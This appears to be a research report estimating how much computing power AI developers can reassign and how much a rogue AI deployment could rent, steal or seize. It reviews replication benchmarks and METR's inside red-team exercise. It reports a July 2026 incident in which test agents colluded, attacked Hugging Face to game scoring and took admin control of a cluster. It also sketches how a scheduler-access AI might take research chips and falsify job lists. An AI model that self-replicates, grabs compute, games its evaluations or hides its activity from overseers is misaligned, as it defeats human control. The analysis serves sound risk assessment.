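A model ten times as large would take less than seven minutes. Inside the data center, every rack that has the parameters can copy them to another, so the number of racks that have them doubles each round. Fourteen rounds would reach over 16,000 racks. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had the computing power of fewer than 10,000 GB200 racks.

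Adapting the software can take much longer, because engineers have to tune it for each type of chip. A developer that already uses several types, such as Anthropic, has done most of this work. Microsoft said on its July 2026 earnings call that its Maia 200 chip now runs both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's.

Most Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips can do both training and inference, but some newer chips are more specialized. One is the chip OpenAI designed for inference, described in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. A fleet with many inference chips could run more copies of a model but would be less useful for training the next one.

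Networks limit training more than inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange results, so the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. Colossus 1 contains several types of Nvidia chip, and *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware) reports that this mix made it unsuitable for training Grok. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX also ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. Anthropic could use the same site for inference because a copy of a model needs fast connections only among the few chips that run it.

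A developer could therefore switch nearly all its research chips to running copies, including copies that generate attempts for reinforcement learning. It would have much more trouble combining serving chips at many sites into one large training run.

### What companies have moved so far

The best-known case is OpenAI's video generator, Sora. OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026, that it would close Sora, a day after updating the product's content policies, according to Sources. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company was finishing a new model for coding and business customers and needed the processors. The week before, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, had told employees that the company was pausing its "side quests" (Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026)).

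OpenAI hasn't said how many chips this freed, but the cost of making videos allows a rough estimate. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* puts a ten-second clip at about $1.30 and 40 minutes of GPU time, which works out at $1.95 per GPU-hour:

GPUs = daily cost ÷ ($1.95 × 24)

Sacra's figure of $15 million a day would pay for about 320,000 GPUs, or 18% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 if each counted as one H100e. The Journal reported losses of only $1 million a day, an amount that would pay for about 21,000 GPUs, or 1.2% of the fleet. The lower number is probably closer for March, because monthly downloads of the app had fallen from 3.3 million in November to 1 million in February. It may still be too low, because any payments from users would have covered part of the cost.

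The Sora app closed on April 26, 33 days after the announcement. Businesses using its API had six months, until September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

In March 2025, OpenAI moved chips from research to serving customers as people rushed to use its new image generator. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that the company took "a bunch of compute" from research, which was "sacrificing the future for the present" (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*). He didn't say how many chips were moved or for how long.

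| Date | What moved | Size | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | OpenAI's research chips to image generation | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| July–December 2025 | Microsoft's new GPUs to its own products and research | Enough to keep Azure's growth from passing 40% | Two quarters |
| March–September 2026 | Sora's chips to a new OpenAI model | Roughly 21,000–320,000 GPUs | 33 days for the app, six months for the API |
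| May–June 2026 | Colossus 1 from SpaceX to Anthropic | 220,000 GPUs, 300 megawatts | One to two months |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra chips to other models in RL | 59% of Astra's chips in that work | One week |

The fastest known move took place inside OpenAI's research fleet, where the company didn't have to consult customers or a new landlord. Delivering Colossus 1's capacity took longer, even though the machines were already running. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) put that capacity at more than 300 megawatts. SpaceX charged a reduced fee through June while it delivered the rest of the capacity in the deal. DeepSeek moves smaller numbers of machines between customers and research every day.

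Microsoft comes closest to having put its own research ahead of customers. Hood said that Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in those two quarters. But the customers affected were mostly new ones that Microsoft couldn't take on or existing ones that it couldn't give more capacity, and some of the GPUs went to its Copilot products rather than to research.

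SpaceX's AI unit cut off existing customers at short notice. The night before the Anthropic deal became public, it told them it would retire eight Grok models on May 15. Willison asks whether those models had been running on Colossus 1, but SpaceX's reasons aren't public. If it retired them to free up chips, those chips went to Anthropic, a tenant, and not to its own researchers. There is no clear public case of a frontier developer shutting out paying customers purely to give its researchers more chips.

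### Who decides, and who would notice

A developer's leaders can reassign any chips they control, but they can't hide a large cut in service. Customers would see errors and tighter usage limits within minutes. Investors would also notice a loss of $2.8 billion in revenue, a sixth of Anthropic's quarterly total.

Smaller cuts are easier to disguise. Lennart Heim, who studies AI computing, told Scientific American that ChatGPT's automatic mode chooses which model answers each question. OpenAI could free chips by sending more questions to a smaller model. Some users would notice worse answers, as Claude's users did in early 2026, but they couldn't tell where the chips had gone. If the leaders took only research chips, their own researchers would be the most likely to notice.

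A government could override many of the contracts. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies put national defense orders ahead of other work. It also protects companies from having to pay damages if obeying such an order makes them break a contract. The president could give the order to chip owners as well as developers. Since five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, the government could combine fleets that no single developer controls. The companies' executives and lawyers would know at once, though the government might order them to keep quiet. Customers would notice as quickly as in the first case, and the companies could challenge the order in court.

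An AI system with access to the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, could start jobs, raise their priority or change a team's quota, even with no legal authority over the chips. Taking chips from customers would set off alarms, so research chips would be the easier target, especially those running interruptible jobs. Alibaba's scheduler can remove such jobs within a minute.

The owner of the data center would probably see nothing strange, because the chips would be busy and the developer would be paying for them as usual. The developer's staff would have the best chance of noticing. At the end of 2025, 1% of OpenAI's fleet was about 17,000 H100e, equal to 2% of its research chips. If the system took that many research chips, a researcher waiting for an experiment to start might not notice. Taking half of the research chips would stop so many experiments that someone would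 check the job list within hours. The system would then need a convincing explanation or a way to falsify the list.

### Would a company accept the cost?

Commercial pressure has mostly moved chips towards paying customers. OpenAI took chips from research in March 2025 and from an unprofitable product a year later. A company that moved chips away from paying customers would lose customers and revenue to its rivals, who could use that revenue to outbid it for the next block of chips.

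Yet a month of redirection costs little compared with what these companies already plan to spend on future models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over the next ten years. A loss of $2.8 billion is about half a percent of that. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in July to expect $856 billion of computing costs and $278 billion of cash burn. Leaders who believed that a month of concentrated work would put them decisively ahead could probably justify the loss. They would find it much harder to justify a year of redirection, or a gamble on a result they thought unlikely.

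Developers may not have to turn anyone away, because their fleets are growing so fast. A fleet that quadruples every year doubles in six months, and one that triples every year doubles in under eight. If a developer kept its existing services at their present size and gave all its new chips to one project, that project would have half the fleet by the time the fleet doubled. The developer would keep its existing revenue but give up growth.

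Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* includes a similar shift. By the end of 2027, the leading company uses only about a fifth of its computing power to serve outside customers, and most of the rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and other research. That fifth is still more than 20 times the computing power it used for customers in 2024, because its total has grown about fortyfold.

Outsiders could detect such a shift only indirectly, from sales that grew more slowly than the company's spending on chips. At Microsoft, for example, Hood explained how the company was dividing its GPUs after a Morgan Stanley analyst asked why capital spending was growing faster than investors had expected while Azure was growing a little more slowly.

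## How much capacity can an unidentified buyer rent?

Someone with no authority over a developer's fleet can still rent chips. Large rentals usually involve contracts between companies that know each other, so a buyer whose identity is unverified can use only part of the market. That part is hard to measure because rental companies publish prices but rarely say how many chips they have free.

SemiAnalysis counted 209 providers of rented GPUs in 2025. Its later report, *The Great GPU Shortage*, groups their rentals by length. Short rentals last less than three months and include on-demand machines, which customers can start and stop as they like. Mid-term contracts run from three months to about three years, and the largest deals last four or five years. Longer and larger deals generally involve more contact between buyer and seller.

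### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

Anyone with a payment card can usually open an account with a hyperscaler, but the account comes with a quota for each type of chip. For high-end GPUs, a new customer's quota is often zero, and the company can refuse a request to raise it. Customers with approved accounts also face limits on how many chips they can rent. Amazon's booking system started in 2023 with a limit of 512 H100s, or 0.003% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025.

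Hyperscalers also typically charge three to six times as much as neoclouds for the same GPU, according to AIMultiple, partly because the price includes support and other services. In spring 2026, customers were competing to rent B200s from Amazon at $14 an hour, on terms that let Amazon take them back at short notice.

Neoclouds charge less, but most large ones want at least a one-year contract and prefer two or three years. Some stopped renting out single machines during the shortage. Customers negotiate prices privately. The largest buyers are AI developers, who sign for 50 to 100 megawatts at a time, enough for about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips.

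A neocloud often borrows against these contracts to buy the chips, so it and its lenders need to know whether the customer can pay. That makes it hard for an unknown buyer to rent thousands of chips. But a credit check reveals little about what the customer will run. In many of the largest deals, the customer also controls the machines' software, so the owner knows less about what the machines are doing.

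### Marketplaces and decentralized networks

Marketplaces let many small owners rent out their chips through one website. On Vast.ai, one of the best known, customers can pay by card or in cryptocurrency, according to a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, *Vast.ai*. The site shows renters which country a machine is in but doesn't name its owner. When the reviewers rented a machine in the Czech Republic, they could only guess which company owned it.

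Nanos and colleagues found that Vast.ai suits individual developers and hobbyists best. Customers work inside a container, an isolated software environment on the owner's machine, and can't use the standard tools for combining several machines into a cluster. Vast.ai offers clusters only on request.

The chips range from gaming cards such as the RTX 3060 to Nvidia's B200, as *Hardware & Tiers* describes. gpu-cost.pages.dev's *Vast.ai GPU rental pricing* (2026) lists median June prices of $1.93 an hour for an H100, $4.00 for an H200 and $4.23 for a B200. Spheron, a competitor of Vast.ai, says that H200s are scarce there and that customers who want H100s typically rent a whole machine of eight.

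Decentralized networks such as Akash also connect small owners with renters, but they record offers and rentals on a blockchain, and renters usually pay in cryptocurrency. A network may have far fewer useful chips available to rent than it has registered, because some may be offline or already rented and others may be too weak for modern models.

Distance is another problem. If a model is too big for one machine, its parts have to exchange data for every token. Suppose a network splits a model across eight sites and data takes 50 milliseconds to get from each site to the next:

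8 × 50 milliseconds = 0.4 seconds per token

Each session would produce at most 2.5 tokens a second, a twentieth of the 50 used in many estimates of how many copies a fleet can run. The network could process many sessions at once, so its total output might still be useful, but the network would be much less useful for an agent that has to finish one long task quickly.

### Advertised and available chips

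An advertised price doesn't mean a chip is available. SemiAnalysis explains that providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so a shortage shows up first as a lack of available machines. In spring 2026, on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had nothing left.

On December 3, 2026, the price-comparison page *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* had 82 listings, and those near the top of its table were for one to eight GPUs each. Some of its prices were probably placeholders or errors. It showed the cloud company RunPod offering an H200 for $0.50 an hour, less than a tenth of the market rate a week earlier, and gave exactly the same price for two other RunPod chips, including AMD's much larger MI300X.

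Advertised prices can also be higher than what buyers pay. In mid-October the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, but an index of neocloud deals was at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised figure came from only 36 listings, and buyers with contracts may have negotiated lower prices than someone who rents a machine online.

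The table compares the parts of the market that have prices from 2026. The block sizes are examples, and a buyer might find more or less on a given day.

| Seller | Price per chip-hour | Size of block | Usual checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscaler | $14 (B200, spring) | Up to 512 H100s by reservation (2023 limit) | Payment details, quota, account review |
| Neocloud, smaller rentals | $2.74 (H100, October) | 64 chips hard to find in spring | Payment details, often a contract |
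| Neocloud or SpaceX, large clusters | $10–12 (SpaceX's Blackwell chips, November) | 20,000 GB300s, from February 2027 | Negotiated contract, credit |
| Marketplace | $1.93 (H100, June) | Often one machine with eight chips | Account and payment details |

The market has loosened since spring, so 64 chips are probably much easier to find now.

### Which chips can run a large model?

Many of the cheapest chips can't run the best open-weight models. The parameters of Kimi K2.6 fill 500 gigabytes, and a standard RTX 4090 gaming card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a renter would need 21 cards just to hold them. Vast.ai has listed a machine with eight RTX 4090s for $3.74 an hour. Those cards appear to have twice the standard memory, but together they would still hold only 384 gigabytes.

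| Eight-chip machine | Total memory | Left after loading Kimi K2.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 4090, as listed on Vast.ai | 384 GB | Doesn't fit |
| H100 | 640 GB | 140 GB |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation card) | 768 GB | 268 GB |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 628 GB |
| B200 | 1,536 GB | 1,036 GB |

The remaining memory has to hold the context of every session. Kimi K2.6 uses 30 kilobytes per token, so a session with 128,000 tokens of input takes nearly 4 gigabytes. Eight H100s could hold about 36 such sessions, and eight H200s about 160. The real numbers would be lower, because the serving software needs some memory too. The workstation cards have enough memory, but it is slower than an H100's, and the cards lack the H100's fast connections between chips.

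Consumer cards are still useful for smaller models. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and fits on one RTX 4090. But a count of rentable GPUs that includes gaming cards is a poor guide to how many copies of a leading model a buyer could run.

### From budget to chips

The number of chips that a budget can rent all year is:

chips = yearly budget ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760)

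At $6 an hour, an H200 costs $52,560 a year, so a buyer with $100 million could rent about 1,900 of them for a year. That is roughly 0.01% of the 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025. The next table shows how the result changes with the chip and the price.

| Chip and price per hour | Chips for $100 million a year | H100e | Share of 16 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H200 at $6 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 0.012% |
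| H200 at $6.53, late November market rate | 1,750 | 1,750 | 0.011% |
| H200 at $5, SpaceX's offer for early 2027 | 2,280 | 2,280 | 0.014% |
| Blackwell at $11, SpaceX's small clusters | 1,040 | 2,630 | 0.016% |
| H100 at $2.74, October deals | 4,170 | 4,170 | 0.026% |

The shares would be about half as large if measured against the 31 million H100e installed by the end of September 2026. A buyer who wanted 1% of the 2025 total would need 160,000 H200s. At $6 an hour each, they would cost $8.4 billion a year, about a fifth of what Anthropic now spends on computing.

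$100 million buys a larger share of capacity when capacity is measured in tokens. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) found that running open-weight models on rented GPUs costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips are fully used. At those prices, $100 million spent over a year would buy 0.8 to 2.3 trillion tokens a day, or 4% to 12% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 in October 2025. However, the open-weight models may be much smaller than GPT-5, and few renters could keep their chips fully used.

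An unidentified buyer would probably run into limits on supply and account size before spending $100 million. A machine with eight H100s costs about $190,000 a year at the October deal price, so $100 million would pay for more than 500 of them for a year. A buyer could plausibly get tens of high-end chips at short notice without speaking to anyone, and perhaps hundreds when chips are plentiful. Thousands would normally require a negotiated contract. These are rough judgments, since no provider publishes how many chips it rents to the customers it knows least about.

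### Rules on identifying customers

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and the US government has tried to apply a similar rule to cloud companies. An executive order of January 2021 required the Commerce Department to propose one, and the department did so in January 2024. Its proposal would make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers when they open an account and while they keep it (Department of Commerce, 2024).

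Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal that would require cloud providers to collect foreign users' names, addresses and financial information, and to certify every year that they were following the rule. Providers would also have to report transactions that could help a foreign customer train a large AI model with potentially malicious capabilities. The proposal also covered resellers of US cloud services. It applied only to foreign customers, but providers would have needed some check on every customer to tell who was foreign.

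The proposal seems never to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025. The think tank ITIF had objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had published little evidence of the threat or of how the rule would reduce it.

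The rule that did take effect, on November 19, 2026, has a different purpose. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it to stop companies from getting around US export controls by renting chips abroad (BIS, 2026). Before then, the controls didn't bar data centers from giving such companies remote access to chips, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had decided in 2009 that its export rules didn't cover providing cloud computing, and confirmed that view in 2014.

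Companies now need a license to export or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says these are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation:

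12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 H100s

Linked data centers count as one. At October's deal price, renting 758 H100s would cost about $18 million a year, so a customer with the $100 million budget could rent well over the threshold. Data centers that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

This rule gives providers a strong reason to find out who owns their larger customers, but it doesn't require them to identify every customer. It doesn't cover smaller rentals, which fall below the threshold. It also doesn't restrict a customer based in a country such as Canada or Germany, whatever it plans to run, if it has no parent company in a listed country.

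Other countries' rules differ widely. Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to collect users' real identities for services such as internet access. The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates those who develop and use AI systems. As adopted in 2024, it didn't require cloud companies to identify everyone who rents chips.

Rules on payments may help identify some buyers. In June 2026, US financial regulators proposed requiring issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, to verify their customers' identities (FinCEN, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, 2026). These checks would give investigators more information after a suspicious payment, but a cloud company couldn't rely on them alone to learn who was renting its chips.

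### How well do the checks work?

There is little direct evidence of how often cloud companies fail to identify a large renter. A provider would certainly notice a customer renting 1,900 H200s, which would cost about $274,000 a day at $6 an hour each and draw nearly 3 megawatts if they used as much power as H100s. It would have more trouble finding out who controls the customer or what the customer is doing, especially if the customer sublets its chips.

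Rentals by Chinese companies show how much capacity foreign buyers could get while the practice was legal. The estimated 300 megawatts that needs new tenants because of the November rule is roughly 200,000 to 360,000 H100e, depending on the chips. That is more than a hundred times what $100 million a year would rent at $6 an hour. Providers had no legal reason to turn these customers away, so the rentals don't show that providers failed to identify anyone.

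Nvidia has added its own checks. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. After the November rule came out, Nvidia also warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). A revenue limit is easier to audit than the identity of every user, but it provides no information about any particular renter.

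Chip sales have a worse record. Smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of H100e into China despite export controls that require sellers to consider who will receive the chips. Unlike a seller, a company renting out chips can switch them off as soon as it discovers a problem. Even so, smuggling on that scale suggests that companies in the chip trade often didn't know, or didn't ask, who the final user would be.

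## How much computing power could a rogue deployment obtain?

An unidentified buyer could plausibly rent tens or perhaps hundreds of high-end chips. A rogue AI system operating outside its developer would face similar limits, though it might also steal computing power. Inside its developer, a rogue system would need neither money nor stolen accounts, because the developer already has the chips and runs the system on some of them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet was about 900 times the size of what $100 million a year would rent. But the company that owns or rents those chips can inspect the jobs running on them and switch the chips off.

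Agents run by a criminal don't count as a rogue deployment under the definition in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), because a human knows about them. They would still compete with rogue deployments for the same poorly guarded machines.

### Living on its own earnings

METR introduced its rogue replication threat model in 2024. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, describe its subject as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. The growth of such a population depends on a loop. Agents earn or steal money, rent chips with it, run more copies on those chips, and have to do all this faster than other people shut the copies down. If the deployment spends everything it earns on rent, then:

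chips next month = chips this month × (earnings per chip-hour ÷ rent per chip-hour) × share that survives

Suppose a rogue deployment rents H200s at $6 an hour each and earns $8 an hour from each. The next table starts with one eight-chip machine and shows how much the outcome depends on the deployment's survival.

| Share surviving each month | Chips after one year | Change in share of the world's chips |
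| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 3 or 4 | Falls |
| 80% | 17 | Falls slightly |
| 95% | 136 | Rises more than sixfold |

In the middle row, the deployment doubles in size in a year, but its share of the world's chips falls because the world's stock grows about 2.6-fold. Even in the last row, three years of growth at the same rate would give the deployment only about 40,000 chips, or less than 0.01% of the world total by then.

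The $8 is invented, and earnings are the weakest part of the loop. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR gave Anthropic's Opus 4.7 internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as possible. The model made nothing in any of four runs. The $5,000 would have rented eight H100s for nine or ten days at October's deal price. Four short runs can't rule out that a newer model, or one willing to commit fraud, would do better. Anthropic earns several times what its chips cost, but it has customers and contracts that a rogue deployment would lack.

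Chips have also become more expensive since METR published its model. In October 2024, $100 million would have rented at least 5,700 H100s for a year at resale prices. At $6 an hour, the same amount rents about 1,900 H200s. Those could run roughly 600 to 2,700 agents based on a frontier model, using the ratio implied by Li and Bye's estimates, or about 30,000 based on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Efficiency gains therefore matter more to an outside deployment than chip prices do, if it uses an open-weight model.

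### Tests of replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench in 2025 to test the separate skills a model would need to copy itself. The benchmark has 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's parameters, installing them on new machines, and staying there. The resource tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

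Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, but the scoring was generous. A model passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeded, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts would pass about half the time. In the real world, failing an identity check once may get the account closed.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves and keeping their access. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It also warned that the tasks are simplified, which partly explains why models can do well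 on RepliBench's money tasks and then earn $0 with a real budget.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research organization Palisade tested the steps together. They gave a model one instruction and a server in which they had deliberately left an easily exploited security flaw. The model had to break in, copy a complete AI system onto the server and get it running.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
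| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | – | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | – | 33% |

The rates exclude runs in which the model refused. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's parameters because they had no access to their own. The open-weight models copied themselves, and the smallest of them fits on a single A100.

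In another test, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of three servers in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction. If every copy made another at that pace, about 54 minutes each, one copy would become a million in 18 hours, but it would run out of machines before then. The three servers had a total of two A100s and one H100, or about 1.6 H100e, and the researchers had rented them for the test. Most web servers have no AI chips. Taking 1% of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 would require half a million machines with one A100 each.

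Spreading also requires each copy to make more than one successor on average:

new copies per copy = servers attacked × success rate

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate fell to 9% on the second server in a chain and 6% on the third. At 6%, each copy would have to find at least 17 suitable servers to keep the population from shrinking. Defenses on real servers would raise that number.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed studies of autonomous replication and seven other properties, and rated none of them above "weakly plausible". But its search ended in August 2025, nine months before Palisade's results. Developers have meanwhile relaxed their rules on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once listed it among the thresholds for stronger safeguards but had dropped it by 2026, and that OpenAI moved it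 to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

### Stolen computing power

Stealing AI computing is already a business. For example, an attacker stole one of METR's API keys in March 2026 and used about $600,000 worth of publicly available models over three weeks (METR, 2026). If the developer's gross margin was 70% and its chips cost $2 per H100e-hour, this was equivalent to using about 180 H100e continuously over that period.

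One stolen key can provide as much computing power as a rack of 72 GB200s. Matching 1% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025 would take about 890 such thefts at once. Together, the stolen keys would be used for $25 million of tokens a day, a seventh of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so any provider would soon notice.

METR missed the theft partly because its staff regularly run huge evaluations and were used to strange error messages. It also received no bill, because the developer had given it the tokens for free, and the key had no spending limit. Once METR realized that the extra use wasn't an evaluation, it revoked the researcher's access and replaced the credentials. A stolen key is most useful where heavy, irregular use is normal, as it is at AI developers and their testers more than almost anywhere else.

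A stolen key gives access only to the models the provider already serves. A rogue copy of a public model could use the key to run more copies of itself without stealing any parameters, but every copy would depend on the developer it was evading.

Botnets, networks of hijacked devices, can be far larger. Mirai infected about 600,000 routers, cameras and similar devices at its peak in 2016. These devices can flood a website with traffic, but they can't run a language model of any size. Even if one device in a hundred had been a computer with an RTX 4090 gaming card, the botnet would have had only 6,000 cards, each able to run a small model.

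### Chips inside the developer

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down.

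METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned Claude. According to 80,000 Hours, he found ways to start an unmonitored cloud job only big enough for about one copy of a frontier model. An agent often works with its user's permissions, so it could get roughly as much computing power as one employee can. One copy here means one set of parameters, running on anything from a machine with eight H200s to a rack of GB200s. It could serve dozens of sessions or more.

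Rein estimated that a model acting this way would be caught within days, or weeks at most. Current models were also poor at planning it. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance when METR asked them to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. Outside artificial tests, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. Agents overstepped their limits mainly to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them.

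METR's access was unusually good, but the companies could withdraw from the exercise without anyone being told and could redact what they had shared. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

### The July 2026 incident

Four months later, agents at OpenAI broke out of a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers July 7 to 13, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks, and while looking for a way to cheat, they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software service.

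The first message on the main board dates from the evening of July 8. More than 50 agents joined within hours, and about 1,200 eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their answers. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was responsible for roughly 5%.

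The 1,200 agents were a large group for a conspiracy, but they would have used only a small share of OpenAI's computing power. They were at most about 6% of the agents OpenAI had launched for the test. If all 1,200 had run at once, they would have needed 860 to 4,000 H100e, at the ratio of computing power to agents implied by Li and Bye's estimates. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have run 0.5 to 2.5 million such agents, so the group was between 0.05% and 0.24% of what the company could run. That share was smaller by July because the fleet had grown.

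OpenAI had also assigned the agents the computing power they misused, so they didn't have to take it from anyone. Most of the activity ended when their runs ended on July 12, and METR doesn't know why so many runs stopped then. METR also cautions that its records omit a small part of the activity and that it relied on AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read most of the transcripts.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident found that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, which supply datasets rather than run large models. On July 19, agents from a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to gain administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's own research environment. An administrator can start new programs across a cluster. Responders later removed six groups of programs and 22 administrator accounts that models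 had created. Control of that environment does not amount to control of the chips that run the models, but it comes much closer than a stolen credit card would.

The next table compares the cases. All figures are shares of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. They would be about half as large if measured against the stock of September 2026.

| Case | Computing power (H100e) | Share |
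| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside: one stolen API key | About 180 | 0.001% |
| Outside: $100 million of H200 rental a year | 1,900 | 0.012% |
| Inside: one set of a frontier model's parameters | Perhaps 8–180 | Up to 0.001% |
| Inside: the 1,200 agents of July 2026 | 860–4,000 | 0.005–0.025% |
| Inside: 1% of OpenAI's fleet | 17,000 | 0.11% |
| Inside: OpenAI's whole fleet | 1.74 million | 11% |

Only the first and fourth rows describe things that have happened. The last row gives a physical limit, which a deployment would reach only if nobody at the company could or would stop it.

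An inside deployment may not last as long as one on rented chips, but 1% of OpenAI's fleet does as much work in one week as 1,900 rented H200s do in about two months.

### Who would contest the chips

An outside deployment that pays to rent computing power competes with every other customer on price. A provider has little reason to turn it away until it suspects fraud or receives a warning, and then it can close the account at once. Renting from many providers would limit the damage from each closure, but it would also mean more identity checks and more payments that someone could trace.

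A rogue deployment looking for weakly protected keys would compete with criminals using similar tools. They would have taken many of the keys already, and their victims would have started watching their bills. In May 2026, two months after losing its key, METR faced another group of attackers, who used AI agents to search for flaws and seemed to want money and possibly access to frontier models. METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated, and later added spending alerts and better monitoring.

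Inside a developer, a rogue deployment would compete for chips mostly with colleagues of the people running the agents, such as researchers. Idle capacity also shrinks every morning when customers return. Heavy use can expose a deployment even if nobody is looking for one. In early July, agents at OpenAI used the shared software service so much that it crashed, and responders investigating the outage found that agents had taken it over.

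Investigators can afford to review the transcripts of a small group of agents, but not necessarily those of a large one. METR used about $400,000 of API credits on its inquiry and had some 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 for each. Reviewing a million at that rate would cost $300 million. The expense is more an obstacle to understanding a large deployment than to stopping it, since a developer can turn agents off without reading what they did.

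Stopping a rogue deployment can mean giving up useful work. OpenAI ended all training and inference of the research model on July 25, six days after the alert that started its response. It was able to do this because only a small number of its staff used the model. Shutting down a model that served most of its customers would have been a much harder decision.

### Would it stall or keep growing?

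The argument that a rogue deployment would stall is that it has to succeed at several things at once. Outside a developer, it needs income, and the only test described here produced none. It needs machines with AI chips, which are scarce and usually have owners who pay for them by the hour. It also has to replace the machines it loses, while each attack or unpaid bill gives defenders new evidence. Inside a developer, agents don't need to earn income or find machines, but they have to leave consistent records in systems that many people can check. METR judged that they weren't capable of this in early 2026.

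*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) offers a reason why small deployments might fail and larger ones succeed. In its mathematical model, agents try to break into computers to gain room for more copies. If they work alone, growth depends on how capable each one is, and the size of the population makes no difference. If they collaborate, the chance of success, p(N), rises with their number, N, and each success adds an average of κ new agents per member. In a simplified version with losses, the population grows when:

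κ × p(N) > share of agents lost between attempts

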